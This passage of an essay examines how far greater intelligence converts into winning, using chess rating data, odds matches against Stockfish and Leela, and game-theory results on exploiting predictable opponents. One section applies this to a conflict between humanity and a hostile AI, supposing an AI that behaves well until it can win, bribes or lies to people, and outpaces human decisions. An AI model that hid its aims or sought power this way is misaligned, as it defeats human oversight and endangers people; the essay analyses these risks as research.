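| 800 | 99% | 100 |

The first 400 points of a rating lead add 41 percentage points to the expected score, and the next 400 add only 8. Expected score differs from win rate because a draw counts as half a win. A player who scores 76% over 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52, drawn 48 and lost none.

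A chess master is rated about 2,200. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human, and the program Stockfish 13 was rated 3,547 in 2021. Comparisons between humans and programs are rough, because ratings are only precise among players who regularly play each other. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) says that a rating of 1,800 from matches between programs is not the same as a rating of 1,800 from human tournaments.

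### How rating grows with computation

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. The team that built IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, had estimated a gain of 200 points in chess.

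Suppose two chess programs are equally strong and one of them gets more computing power. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, its expected score rises from 50% to 80% with ten times the computing power, 94% with a hundred times and 98.5% with a thousand times. The gains against a fixed opponent therefore shrink quickly. The 242 figure may include some gains that came from better software, since hardware and software improved together. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level.

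A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess to question I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the efficiency of chess software grew exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine's intelligence would improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve just three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 100, and intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post presents this as plausible and argues that people who believe in an explosion have to show why machine design would be different.

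The argument treats the Elo rating as the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 Elo points of lead multiplies the ratio of game points won to game points lost by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in that ratio. On the figures from Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power multiplies the ratio by about four. Returns still diminish, because the ratio grows more slowly than the computing power, but they are far better than logarithmic. If machine design followed the same rule, the machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve about 260 times as fast as the one with 100. Intelligence would grow roughly as time to the power 2.5, which is much faster than linear growth but still not an explosion in Good's sense. The chess results don't show whether Elo or the ratio is the better guide to machine design.

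### Shrinking gains and draws

Recent tests show gains that shrink even on the Elo scale. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess program from scratch in two and a half days on a machine rented for $43.20. Braun measured how the program's rating depended on the number of searches it made before each move. In each search, the program follows one line of play a little further and evaluates the position it reaches. With no search, it plays the move its neural network rates highest.

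| Searches per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in searches gives the program an expected score of about 69% against the same program with 10,000 searches. Even at its strongest, the program was still about 400 points below Stockfish 13, so this curve doesn't show that it was approaching a ceiling in chess. The small network that guides every search probably causes much of the limit. The deeper searches also ran more lines at once, which makes each search a little less useful.

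Among the strongest programs, much of the flattening comes from the game itself, because chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, though nobody has proved it. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* set copies of Stockfish 14 against each other with different thinking times. Going from one second to two added 37 points, and the next three doublings added 35, 15 and 27. Between 75% and 89% of the games were drawn. In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass puts the gain from doubling a program's speed at about 70 points in the past and almost zero for today's best programs. His current estimate is too low for Stockfish 14 at these short times, but he is right that the gain has shrunk.

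When most games are draws, a large difference in skill can produce a small difference in rating. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. The testers played games in pairs, with each program taking each colour once from the same opening position. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by 108 rating points when each side had about ten seconds for the game, but by only 72 when each had about a minute. The share of pairs that ended level rose from 45% to 62%.

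The older program was still much weaker by other measures. In the one-minute games, it won 131 pairs and lost 13,475. To play as well as Stockfish 17, it needed about six times as much time at the faster speed and about sixteen times as much at the slower speed. Balanced starting positions give the better player fewer chances to turn its skill into wins. When the testers used openings that favoured one side, Stockfish 17's lead was almost the same at both speeds, at 165 points in the faster games and 164 in the slower ones.

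Wikipedia's article *Elo rating* estimates that a top program would score at least 25% even against a perfect player from the usual starting position. If so, a perfect player would be at most 191 Elo points ahead of today's best programs, and a superintelligence playing ordinary chess against a human using one of those programs would often have to accept a draw. But the programs still have some room to improve. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more.

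### How a flat curve can mean total defeat

A smaller gain in expected score can still decide a match of several games. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen compares Carlsen's peak rating with that of Komodo, which was probably the strongest program in 2016. Komodo's rating of 3,358 is 476 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 94% per game. Carlsen would have to win at least three games to win a five-game match. If he has a 6% chance in each game, he would do so about once in 500 matches, so Komodo would win 99.8% of the time.

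This calculation treats the expected score as a win rate and ignores draws, so it may slightly understate Komodo's chance of winning a match. Komodo could also score 94% by winning 88% of its games and drawing the other 12%. It would then never lose a match, and would fail to win one only if all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches.

Draws give more protection when the players are closer in strength. Suppose the better player wins one game in ten and draws the rest, which gives an expected score of 55% and a rating lead of only 35 points. A five-game match is tied 59% of the time, but a 50-game match is tied only 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the better player wins. So a weaker side that can nearly always hold a draw is fairly safe in a single encounter, but if one defeat is enough to ruin it, it is almost certain to be ruined over a long series of encounters.

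### Handicap stones in Go

Go games almost never end in a draw under modern rules, because the second player receives compensation that includes half a point. Differences in skill therefore continue to produce wins and losses. Thompson and colleagues rate the program AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3,800. If these ratings are accurate, the program's expected score against Shin is 99.95%.

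Go players traditionally even out such a difference by letting the weaker player put extra stones on the board before the game begins. One experienced user of KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated in 2023 that it could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer thought two stones was more accurate for the very best professionals at tournament speed, and three or four plausible for weaker professionals or very fast games. Both estimates are impressions rather than results of formal matches. If they are about right, an advantage that wins practically every game played without a handicap is worth only a few extra stones on a board with 361 points.

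The developer also thought that strong human players probably did better than KataGo when giving much weaker opponents more than six stones, because the program had learned little about what such opponents find difficult. A program that learned from millions of human games might therefore give more stones than KataGo can.

### Can skill replace a missing queen?

Chess players use odds for the same purpose. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and the handicap at which the two sides score equally shows how much material the difference in skill is worth. Skill can make up for missing pieces only if the opponent makes mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, a player who starts a queen or rook down would almost certainly lose every game, however skilled.

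In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 at various odds. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game, according to the Elo formula. With an extra queen, titotal avoided obvious blunders, exchanged pieces whenever possible, and lost only one game in ten. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would make this 27 against 18 and leave Stockfish with far fewer pieces for setting traps. Stockfish still lost when given more time to calculate.

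With other handicaps, titotal found it much harder to win. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal won two games and lost two. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to win one. The two handicaps are close in material, since a rook is usually counted as 5 points and two bishops as 6. But a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

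An extra piece is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run a group of programs that specialise in odds games. Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, a title one level below grandmaster, but only about 600 to a player rated 1,800. For an average eight-year-old it might be worth 50, because the child will probably give a piece away anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, who played in local tournaments, even when he started without a queen.

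### The Leela odds bots

Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that uses a neural network, has since done far better than Stockfish with missing pieces. Its odds bots look for moves that humans are likely to answer badly, whereas Stockfish plans for the best possible reply. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that an early odds bot lost a ten-game match 7–3 to David Navara, also a grandmaster. By December 2024, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, nobody had managed even a level score against the knight-odds bot at any speed.

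| Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, by July 2025 | queen | bullet | drawn match |
| Hikaru Nakamura, by July 2025 | knight | blitz | won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, by July 2025 | rook | blitz | won 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | rook | classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | queen for a knight | blitz | lost 14–20 |

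Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best players in the world at blitz chess, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and at bullet, which is even faster. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura won two games against Leela at rook odds, drew five and lost seven, despite having the first move in eight of the fourteen. After losing heavily at knight odds, Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make a bigger difference. Leela's hardware had improved between the two matches, but Kaufman thought this had helped only modestly.

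The Jerusalem event gave the humans much more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, in up to twelve games at once. At rook odds it scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, for a performance rating of 2,321. That rating may be a little low, because many of the humans were young players who had probably improved faster than their official ratings.

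The humans who beat Leela had to play extremely well. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on the website's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated and gradually won back the missing rook, until one serious error made the game close. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at this speed, a human would need a rating of about 2,400 to play Leela evenly at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. Without a handicap, a player rated 2,400 would be expected to score only about 0.1% against a program rated 3,550. The rook is therefore worth more than 1,000 rating points to that player, though only a strong master could gain that much from it.

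The most recent completed challenge used a larger handicap of six points on the usual scale of piece values, with Leela giving up its queen and the human a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games played within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then added one second a move to the human's three minutes, and titled players played more than 400 more games. Only Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, finished ahead, after losing on the first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Xiong said that practising very fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped a lot. A new challenge, in which Leela gives up both knights, opened on 21 March.

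These results differ sharply from titotal's experiment, in which a player rated 1,100 easily beat Stockfish after being given an extra queen. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a human needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even with its queen-odds bot in blitz. The short time limit explains some of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the bot's better use of human mistakes, since Stockfish was already far stronger than any human in ordinary chess. We can therefore learn from testing one program that its skill is enough to overcome a given handicap, but not that a larger handicap would be safe against a program that is better at playing humans.

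### What thinking time gives the human

Leela's results at rook odds also depend heavily on how long the human can think. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2,714, the rook-odds bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2,909, almost 600 points above its 2,321 in the slower Jerusalem games. Over 40 moves, the players in Jerusalem had about 110 minutes each, about 25 times the little over four minutes that most of the grandmasters had in blitz. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the extra time went almost entirely to the humans.

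Some of the 600 points may come from the difference between the two groups of opponents. Leela tends to do better against stronger players, partly because it allows early draws by repetition when it is still far behind. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. Against the stronger players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance was 2,417, which would reduce the gap to about 490 points. The smaller gap still works out to about 350 points per tenfold increase in the human's thinking time, well above the 242 Thompson and colleagues found per tenfold increase in computing power.

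The queen-for-knight challenge gives similar evidence. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points after the organisers added an extra second a move. Beating it usually took more than 70 moves, so the extra second gave a human over a minute on top of the initial three minutes. Many of the humans had also gained experience by then, which must explain some of the drop.

The flat part of the curve therefore depends on both players. A careful human with enough time makes fewer of the mistakes Leela relies on, so extra skill helps Leela less. If that human has to hurry, Leela can give away another piece and still win.

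### What carries over to conflicts outside chess

titotal wrote about the experiment in order to answer an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the amateur simply can't expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similar advantage. They would control the world's armies, while the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers.

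titotal does not claim to know how large the advantage would have to be. An extra queen gives a player 30% more material, but generals have won battles against far worse odds than that. Secrets, new technology and betrayal have no place in chess, and titotal expects all of them to favour the more intelligent side. The claim is only that some imbalance of resources is too large for any intelligence to overcome, so "the smarter side wins" is not an argument on its own.

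Some commenters replied that the experiment is almost useless for predicting real conflicts, because the number of pieces an amateur needs to beat Stockfish doesn't show what resources humanity would need against an AI. Others pointed out that Stockfish was never designed to play without a queen, and the Leela bots have since proved them right. One commenter defended the experiment, arguing that it would have been alarming if Stockfish had kept winning with hardly any pieces, so its defeat is at least weak evidence that there is less reason for alarm.

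The odds bots' results are consistent with titotal's general claim, since Leela does lose when the handicap is large enough and the human is good enough. But they give strong reason to doubt any confident estimate of how large the handicap or how good the human must be. Two years of work on the bots raised the rating a human needs at knight odds by more than most players gain in a lifetime, with no change in the rules or the pieces.

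Miles's strongest objection would be that a hostile AI could influence the odds by choosing when to act. In chess, both players know the handicap before the first move, but a hostile AI would have every reason to behave well until it had enough resources to win. Several commenters pointed out that detecting such an AI would itself be a contest of intelligence, and titotal's argument assumes that people have already won that contest. Resources can also change hands in ways that chess pieces can't. Humanity is made up of billions of people with different interests, and some of them might help the AI, for instance because it bribed or lied to them.

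Thinking time may matter even more. In Jerusalem, Leela had to wait while its opponents thought for up to several minutes about a single move, but an opponent in a real conflict does not have to wait its turn. If a superintelligence thought and acted much faster than people, the conflict would be closer to blitz, which gave Leela an extra 500 or 600 rating points or so in the rook-odds games.

Other differences between chess and a real conflict favour the humans. Leela has complete information about the board and the rules, while an AI in a conflict might lack information such as the location of a navy's submarines. The Leela bots also get unlimited practice, with more than a million games played against people, and can play again after a loss. An AI caught trying to seize power might not get a second attempt.

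Humans in a conflict could also get help, which the organisers of the odds matches forbid. titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a more intelligent one they can't. Chess strongly supports this. A beginner with an extra rook who copied Stockfish's moves would beat Leela practically every time, and would almost certainly beat a perfect player too.

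## How much can the smarter player win against an opponent it knows nothing about?

Stockfish can beat any human at chess without knowing anything about its opponent, because a bad move loses ground even if the other player did not expect it. In rock-paper-scissors, no single move is bad, so a player loses in the long run only if the opponent can predict their moves. A superintelligence would therefore only break even, on average, against a child who rolled a die to choose each move.

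### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a zero-sum game has a value if it has two players, each has a finite number of strategies, and both may choose among their strategies at random. A player's mix is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses each strategy. Suppose Ann's mix is *x*, Ben's is *y*, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is the amount Ann wins on average. The minimax theorem states that

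max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)].

On the left side, Ann has to announce her mix, and Ben picks the reply that is worst for her. On the right side, Ben has to announce his mix, and Ann picks the reply that is best for her. The two sides are equal, so Ann does no better by choosing second, and this common amount is called the value of the game.

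So a player with an equilibrium strategy could publish it and lose nothing on average. Ann could tell Ben that she chooses a hand by tossing a coin, as long as he doesn't see how it lands.

The random choice is essential. If either Ann or Ben had to announce a fixed move in rock-paper-scissors, the other would win every time.

The guarantee also applies only to Ann's average result. If she were playing for her life instead of a pound, tossing a coin would still leave her with an even chance of dying.

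### A slightly predictable opponent

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. On average, this strategy wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third against any opponent, so its average score is 0, even against someone who plays rock every time. A player who wants to win on average has to use a different strategy.

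Suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, choosing every move independently. Always playing paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average of 0.10 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors loses an average of 0.10.

A player who knows nothing about the opponent has to discover this bias by counting. A standard test compares the share of rocks with the third that a fair player would produce. If the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and should detect the bias 80% of the time, the number of rounds it needs is

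*n* = [(1.96 × √(1/3 × 2/3) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 1/3)]² ≈ 400.

At ten seconds a round, that takes over an hour, and a player who waited for the result would miss out on about 40 points. If the bias were half as large, the test would need about four times as many rounds, and the player would gain half as much per round by exploiting it. Greater intelligence does not help much here, because the counts contain all the evidence that independent moves provide.

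A player can start favouring paper before the evidence is strong, because doing so loses nothing on average against an opponent who chooses at random. The risk is that the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

The smarter player can win much more against an opponent who follows a fixed rule. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies learners who see only the opponent's moves, without knowing the rules of the game or ever finding out who won a round. One opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the learner's last one. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner can play each move once, note each reply, and win every round from the fifth onwards. Another opponent believes that the learner's least-used move is overdue and plays to beat it. The learner can win every round against this opponent from the ninth onwards.

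A learner who doesn't know an opponent's rule can list the possible rules, predict whatever most of them predict, and cross out the ones that turn out wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner who starts with 1,000 makes no more than ten mistakes. This assumes the opponent follows its rule perfectly, and a person who follows one only loosely would take longer to learn to predict.

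### The most that a bias can cost

There is a general limit on exploitation. Suppose all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the opponent's mix is *q*, and an equilibrium mix for the opponent is *q*\*. Then no player, however intelligent, can earn more than

value of the game + Σ |*q*ⱼ − *q*\*ⱼ|,

where the sum adds up how far each move's probability is from its equilibrium probability. The proof takes two steps. Against *q*\*, nobody can earn more than the value. Changing *q*\* into *q* shifts some probability between moves, and each unit of change in a move's probability can alter the average result by at most one point.

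For the opponent who favours rock, the total distance is 0.067 + 0.033 + 0.033 = 0.133, and the best response earns 0.10. For Ann, who favours her right hand, the total distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Ben's 20 pence a round was the maximum.

The mix *q* has to be the opponent's mix given everything the other player knows. Someone who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move the right share of the time, but can lose every round to a player who has spotted the sequence.

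### The risk of leaving the equilibrium

A player who exploits a bias becomes predictable too. The table compares three ways of playing against someone who seems to favour rock.

| Strategy | Average if the opponent plays 40/30/30 | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.067 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.10 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the gain and takes a third of the risk. It comes from a method called restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the player's model with some probability and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. In this example, a player who is less than about 83% sure of the model should stay with the equilibrium mix. Between 83% and 95%, the middle strategy is best, and above 95% the player should always play paper. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022)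 reports that such compromises can make a player much harder to exploit while giving up only a little of the gain.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, went further and looked for ways to exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. It is possible if the opponent gives what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by using a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies, so the player earns more than the value just by playing safely.

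Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, because every move earns 0 against the equilibrium mix. Suppose we add a fourth move, feather, which loses to the other three. The equilibrium mix never uses feather, and it earns a point each time the opponent does. The player can then risk that point and still expect at least to break even. Playing paper risks at most one point a round, so the player can try it for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the player loses the point and returns to the equilibrium mix. If the opponent plays rock, the player has two points to risk.

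The player must not count lucky wins toward the amount it can risk. If the equilibrium mix happens to produce paper against the opponent's rock, the player wins a point, but the mix earns 0 on average against rock, so the amount it can risk doesn't grow. With this rule, the player's expected total never falls below the value of the game.

The method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game as large as full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore start with an imperfect strategy and guarantee only that exploiting the opponent won't make the player's worst case any worse. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also consider the traditional standard of safety too strict, because in large games even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone may have weaknesses. Wang, Boularias and colleagues, in *Balancing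 Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, accept a small risk. Their player keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's actual strategy, and begins to exploit only after enough observations.

A superintelligence that insisted on complete safety would thus win nothing from a biased human at rock-paper-scissors. To win anything, it would have to bet that the human was not setting a trap.

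### How much more complex must the winner be?

Few people randomize every decision. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) studies how well a simple player can do against a more complex one when both have limits. Its players are automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A machine that always guesses the hand where Ann last hid the coin needs two states, one for each hand.

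In Ben-Porath's model, two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and their payoffs are long-run averages. Before the game starts, each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, to play for them. Ann's has *n* states, and Ben's has *Q*(*n*), which is at least *n*. The main theorem is that if ln *Q*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round. This condition holds if *Q*(*n*) is any fixed power of *n*, so Ben's advantage disappears in the limit even if his automaton has *n*¹⁰ states.

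The other theorem concerns still larger machines. If *Q*(*n*) is at least *n* times the number of different automata Ann could choose from, Ben has a single automaton that, in the long run, does as well against each of them as if he knew her next move. In the coin game, he wins every round after a certain point.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives a more precise threshold. In the coin game, Ben can predict Ann almost perfectly if his machine has more than about 2ⁿ states, but he falls slightly short with about 1.999ⁿ. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) gives a similar figure for a machine that beats every opponent with *n* states, and notes that the winner hardly ever needs to work out the opponent's whole design.

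These theorems are less reassuring for the simpler player than they sound, because a machine with an enormous number of states may need only a small memory. In Ben-Porath's proof, Ann chooses a list of *n* random moves in advance and repeats it endlessly. Ben can only beat the list by remembering it. A list of *n* coin tosses contains *n* bits, and a memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If Ann's list has a million tosses, Ben's machine needs about 2^1,000,000 states, which an ordinary memory of 125 kilobytes has. A cheap phone could record the list the first time through and win every round after that.

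Ann's protection is the time Ben needs to learn. Neyman and Spencer report that a much more complex player can win as much as if it saw each move in advance once the number of rounds is far greater than *n* log *n*. They also mention a conjecture that the more complex player gains nothing if the number of rounds is far smaller than *n* log *n*, even with unlimited states. No machine can outguess a person who decides each move with a new coin toss instead of reusing a list.

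### Can a weaker player just copy?

Imitation is another simple way to play. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) grew out of an experiment in which people competed against computer programs in a simulated two-firm market. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

Their theorems concern symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same moves and payoffs. The imitator copies the opponent's last move if that move earned strictly more than the imitator's last move, and otherwise repeats its own. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, never makes a mistake, plans infinitely far ahead, and tries to maximize its lead in total payoff.

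In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight. The opponent leads by 3 points after the first round, but the imitator then goes straight in every later round, so the opponent cannot increase its lead, however clever it is.

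In every symmetric game with two moves, the opponent's total lead over an imitator never exceeds the largest lead possible in one round, however many rounds they play. The same holds in many economic models, including some versions of price competition, contributions to public goods and arms races. In any symmetric game with a finite number of moves, the lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a version of rock-paper-scissors, a group of moves in which every move loses to another in the group. In rock-paper-scissors, an imitator can lose every round because it copies the opponent's last move, and the opponent can play whatever beats that move.

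This is a strong result, but it covers only the difference between the two players' payoffs. In the game of chicken, the imitator and the opponent both get 0 in every round after the first, though they could have had 3 each. An imitator in an arms race might keep up with its opponent while both ruin themselves.

The assumption of symmetry is also doubtful for humans facing a superintelligence, because people can copy a price or a troop movement but not a weapon they don't know how to build. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the result to some symmetric games with more than two players, but proves that imitators can lose in others.

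Blum and Dutz describe a different copying method, by Feldman and colleagues, that also works in rock-paper-scissors. It applies to any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, and the copier does not need to know the rules or the results. The copier plays rock against paper about as often as it plays paper against rock, and does the same for every other pair of moves. Its wins and losses then roughly cancel out, so its average score approaches 0 even against an opponent who knows the game perfectly.

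### Chimpanzees at the equilibrium

Chimpanzees also do surprisingly well in simple competitive games. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play for food by pressing left or right on touch panels. The Matcher won if both chose the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they chose different sides.

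The researchers used three versions of the game that differed only in the Matcher's rewards. Oddly, these differences change the Mismatcher's equilibrium strategy rather than the Matcher's. If a match on the left earns the Matcher four times as much as a match on the right, the Matcher could exploit a Mismatcher who chose both sides equally often by always going left. The Mismatcher has to choose right 80% of the time to make both sides equally attractive to the Matcher.

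| Version | Mismatcher's share of right choices at equilibrium | Chimpanzees' actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 79% |

Two groups of humans, in Japan and in Bossou, Guinea, played the third version. Their choices were about 13 percentage points from the equilibrium on average, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees. The difference remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds. In the coin game, a player with a bias of 13 points could lose up to about 26 pence a round, compared with 4 pence for a player with a bias of 2 points.

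The comparison is imperfect because the chimpanzees were mothers playing their own children, while the humans played strangers, and the rewards differed. Martin and colleagues argue that neither difference explains the result. They tentatively suggest that chimpanzees may have kept a talent for tracking competitors that humans lost as language developed.

The result shows that a less intelligent player can be closer to the equilibrium than a more intelligent one, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees would be hard to exploit. Martin and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the players' choices, after leaving out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions because of extreme bias to one side. The model predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the humans', because the chimpanzees responded more strongly to what their opponents had just done. A superintelligence that learned this pattern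 might win more from them than the overall frequencies of their choices suggest.

### Does unpredictability rule out a superhuman strategist?

Mehmet Ismail, a political economist at King's College London, has tried to turn human unpredictability into a proof. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, shows that four assumptions contradict one another:

1. The machine cannot perfectly predict the human's strategy, because the human is free to choose a different one.
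2. The human has access to the machine's strategy.
3. The human is rational and always chooses a best response to that strategy.
4. The machine is superhuman. It outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and it can earn at least the human average in every game.

A player outperforms an opponent if it earns more in total when the two play the game in both roles. The proof uses the centipede game, which is not zero-sum. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. The table shows a version with six turns.

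| Game stops at turn | Who stops it | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first player | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | second player | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | first player | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | second player | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | first player | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | second player | 5 | 8 |
| never | nobody | 8 | 7 |

At turn 6, the second player does better by stopping. The first player can foresee this, so they do better by stopping at turn 5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn back to turn 1, so two perfectly rational players would end up with 2 points and 1 point. Real people usually continue for several turns and earn more. Ismail estimates from a review of experiments that people average more than 4.3 points in a game of this length.

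A machine that nearly always stopped at turn 1 could not earn that much, so the machine has to let the game continue fairly often. Suppose the machine moves first and plans to stop at turn 5. The human, who can see this plan, stops at turn 4 and gets 6 points to the machine's 3. If the human moves first and the machine plans to stop at turn 6, the human stops at turn 5 and gets 6 points to the machine's 5. In both cases the human outperforms the machine, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

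The proof depends mostly on the human's access to the machine's strategy. Ismail compares this to consulting a chess program during a game, but a hostile superintelligence would have good reason to hide its strategy. Ismail also proves that any three of the assumptions are consistent, so if the human has no access to the machine's strategy, the machine can be superhuman even when the human is rational and unpredictable. One of Ismail's recommendations is to give selected researchers access to superhuman machines.

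The other assumptions are demanding too. Finding the best response is easy in a game with six turns, but no human could do it in chess, even with a full description of how Stockfish chooses its moves. A prediction can also be useful even when the opponent is free to depart from it. Ben often guessed wrong but still profited from Ann's habit. And by Ismail's definition, a machine stops being superhuman if a human outperforms it in a single game, so a machine that lost at the centipede game wouldn't qualify even if it could win every war.

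### Where the guarantee runs out

The minimax theorem gives humans a sound defence in zero-sum games, but only if they can play the equilibrium strategy. Most people can't do this unaided, even in rock-paper-scissors. They tend to open with rock, and they often repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost, according to research cited in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). They can pick up simple patterns in an opponent's rock-paper-scissors play but struggle with more complex ones, according to *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025). Wang and colleagues found that leading language models of 2025 beat opponents that followed a pattern more often than people did.

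A person who randomises badly can easily fix this by rolling a die, or by using a phone if the opponent has not tampered with it. But this only helps someone who knows the right probabilities, and in a large game nobody does. Jeary and Turrini put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10¹⁶¹, compared with about 10⁴³ for chess.

Libratus, a program that defeated top professionals at this form of poker, used a simplified game that grouped similar hands and similar bets. Its makers computed a strategy close to equilibrium for the smaller game and translated it back to the full one. Hidden cards make a strategy harder to compute than in chess, where a program can ignore every position that can no longer arise. In poker, the best play in one part of the game depends on what a player would have done with other cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information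 Games* (2017) develops ways to recompute part of a strategy during a hand while limiting the weaknesses this creates.

In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the smarter player can win a great deal without a model of its opponent. People make mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, that cost them money even against a player who is only trying to play safely. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts, and they are much like the human errors that let Stockfish win at chess. Most real conflicts are more like poker than rock-paper-scissors in this respect, since they have many possible actions, some of them plainly bad. In such a conflict, a superintelligence could expect to gain from human errors before it had learned anything about its particular opponents, though its own strategy would contain errors too.

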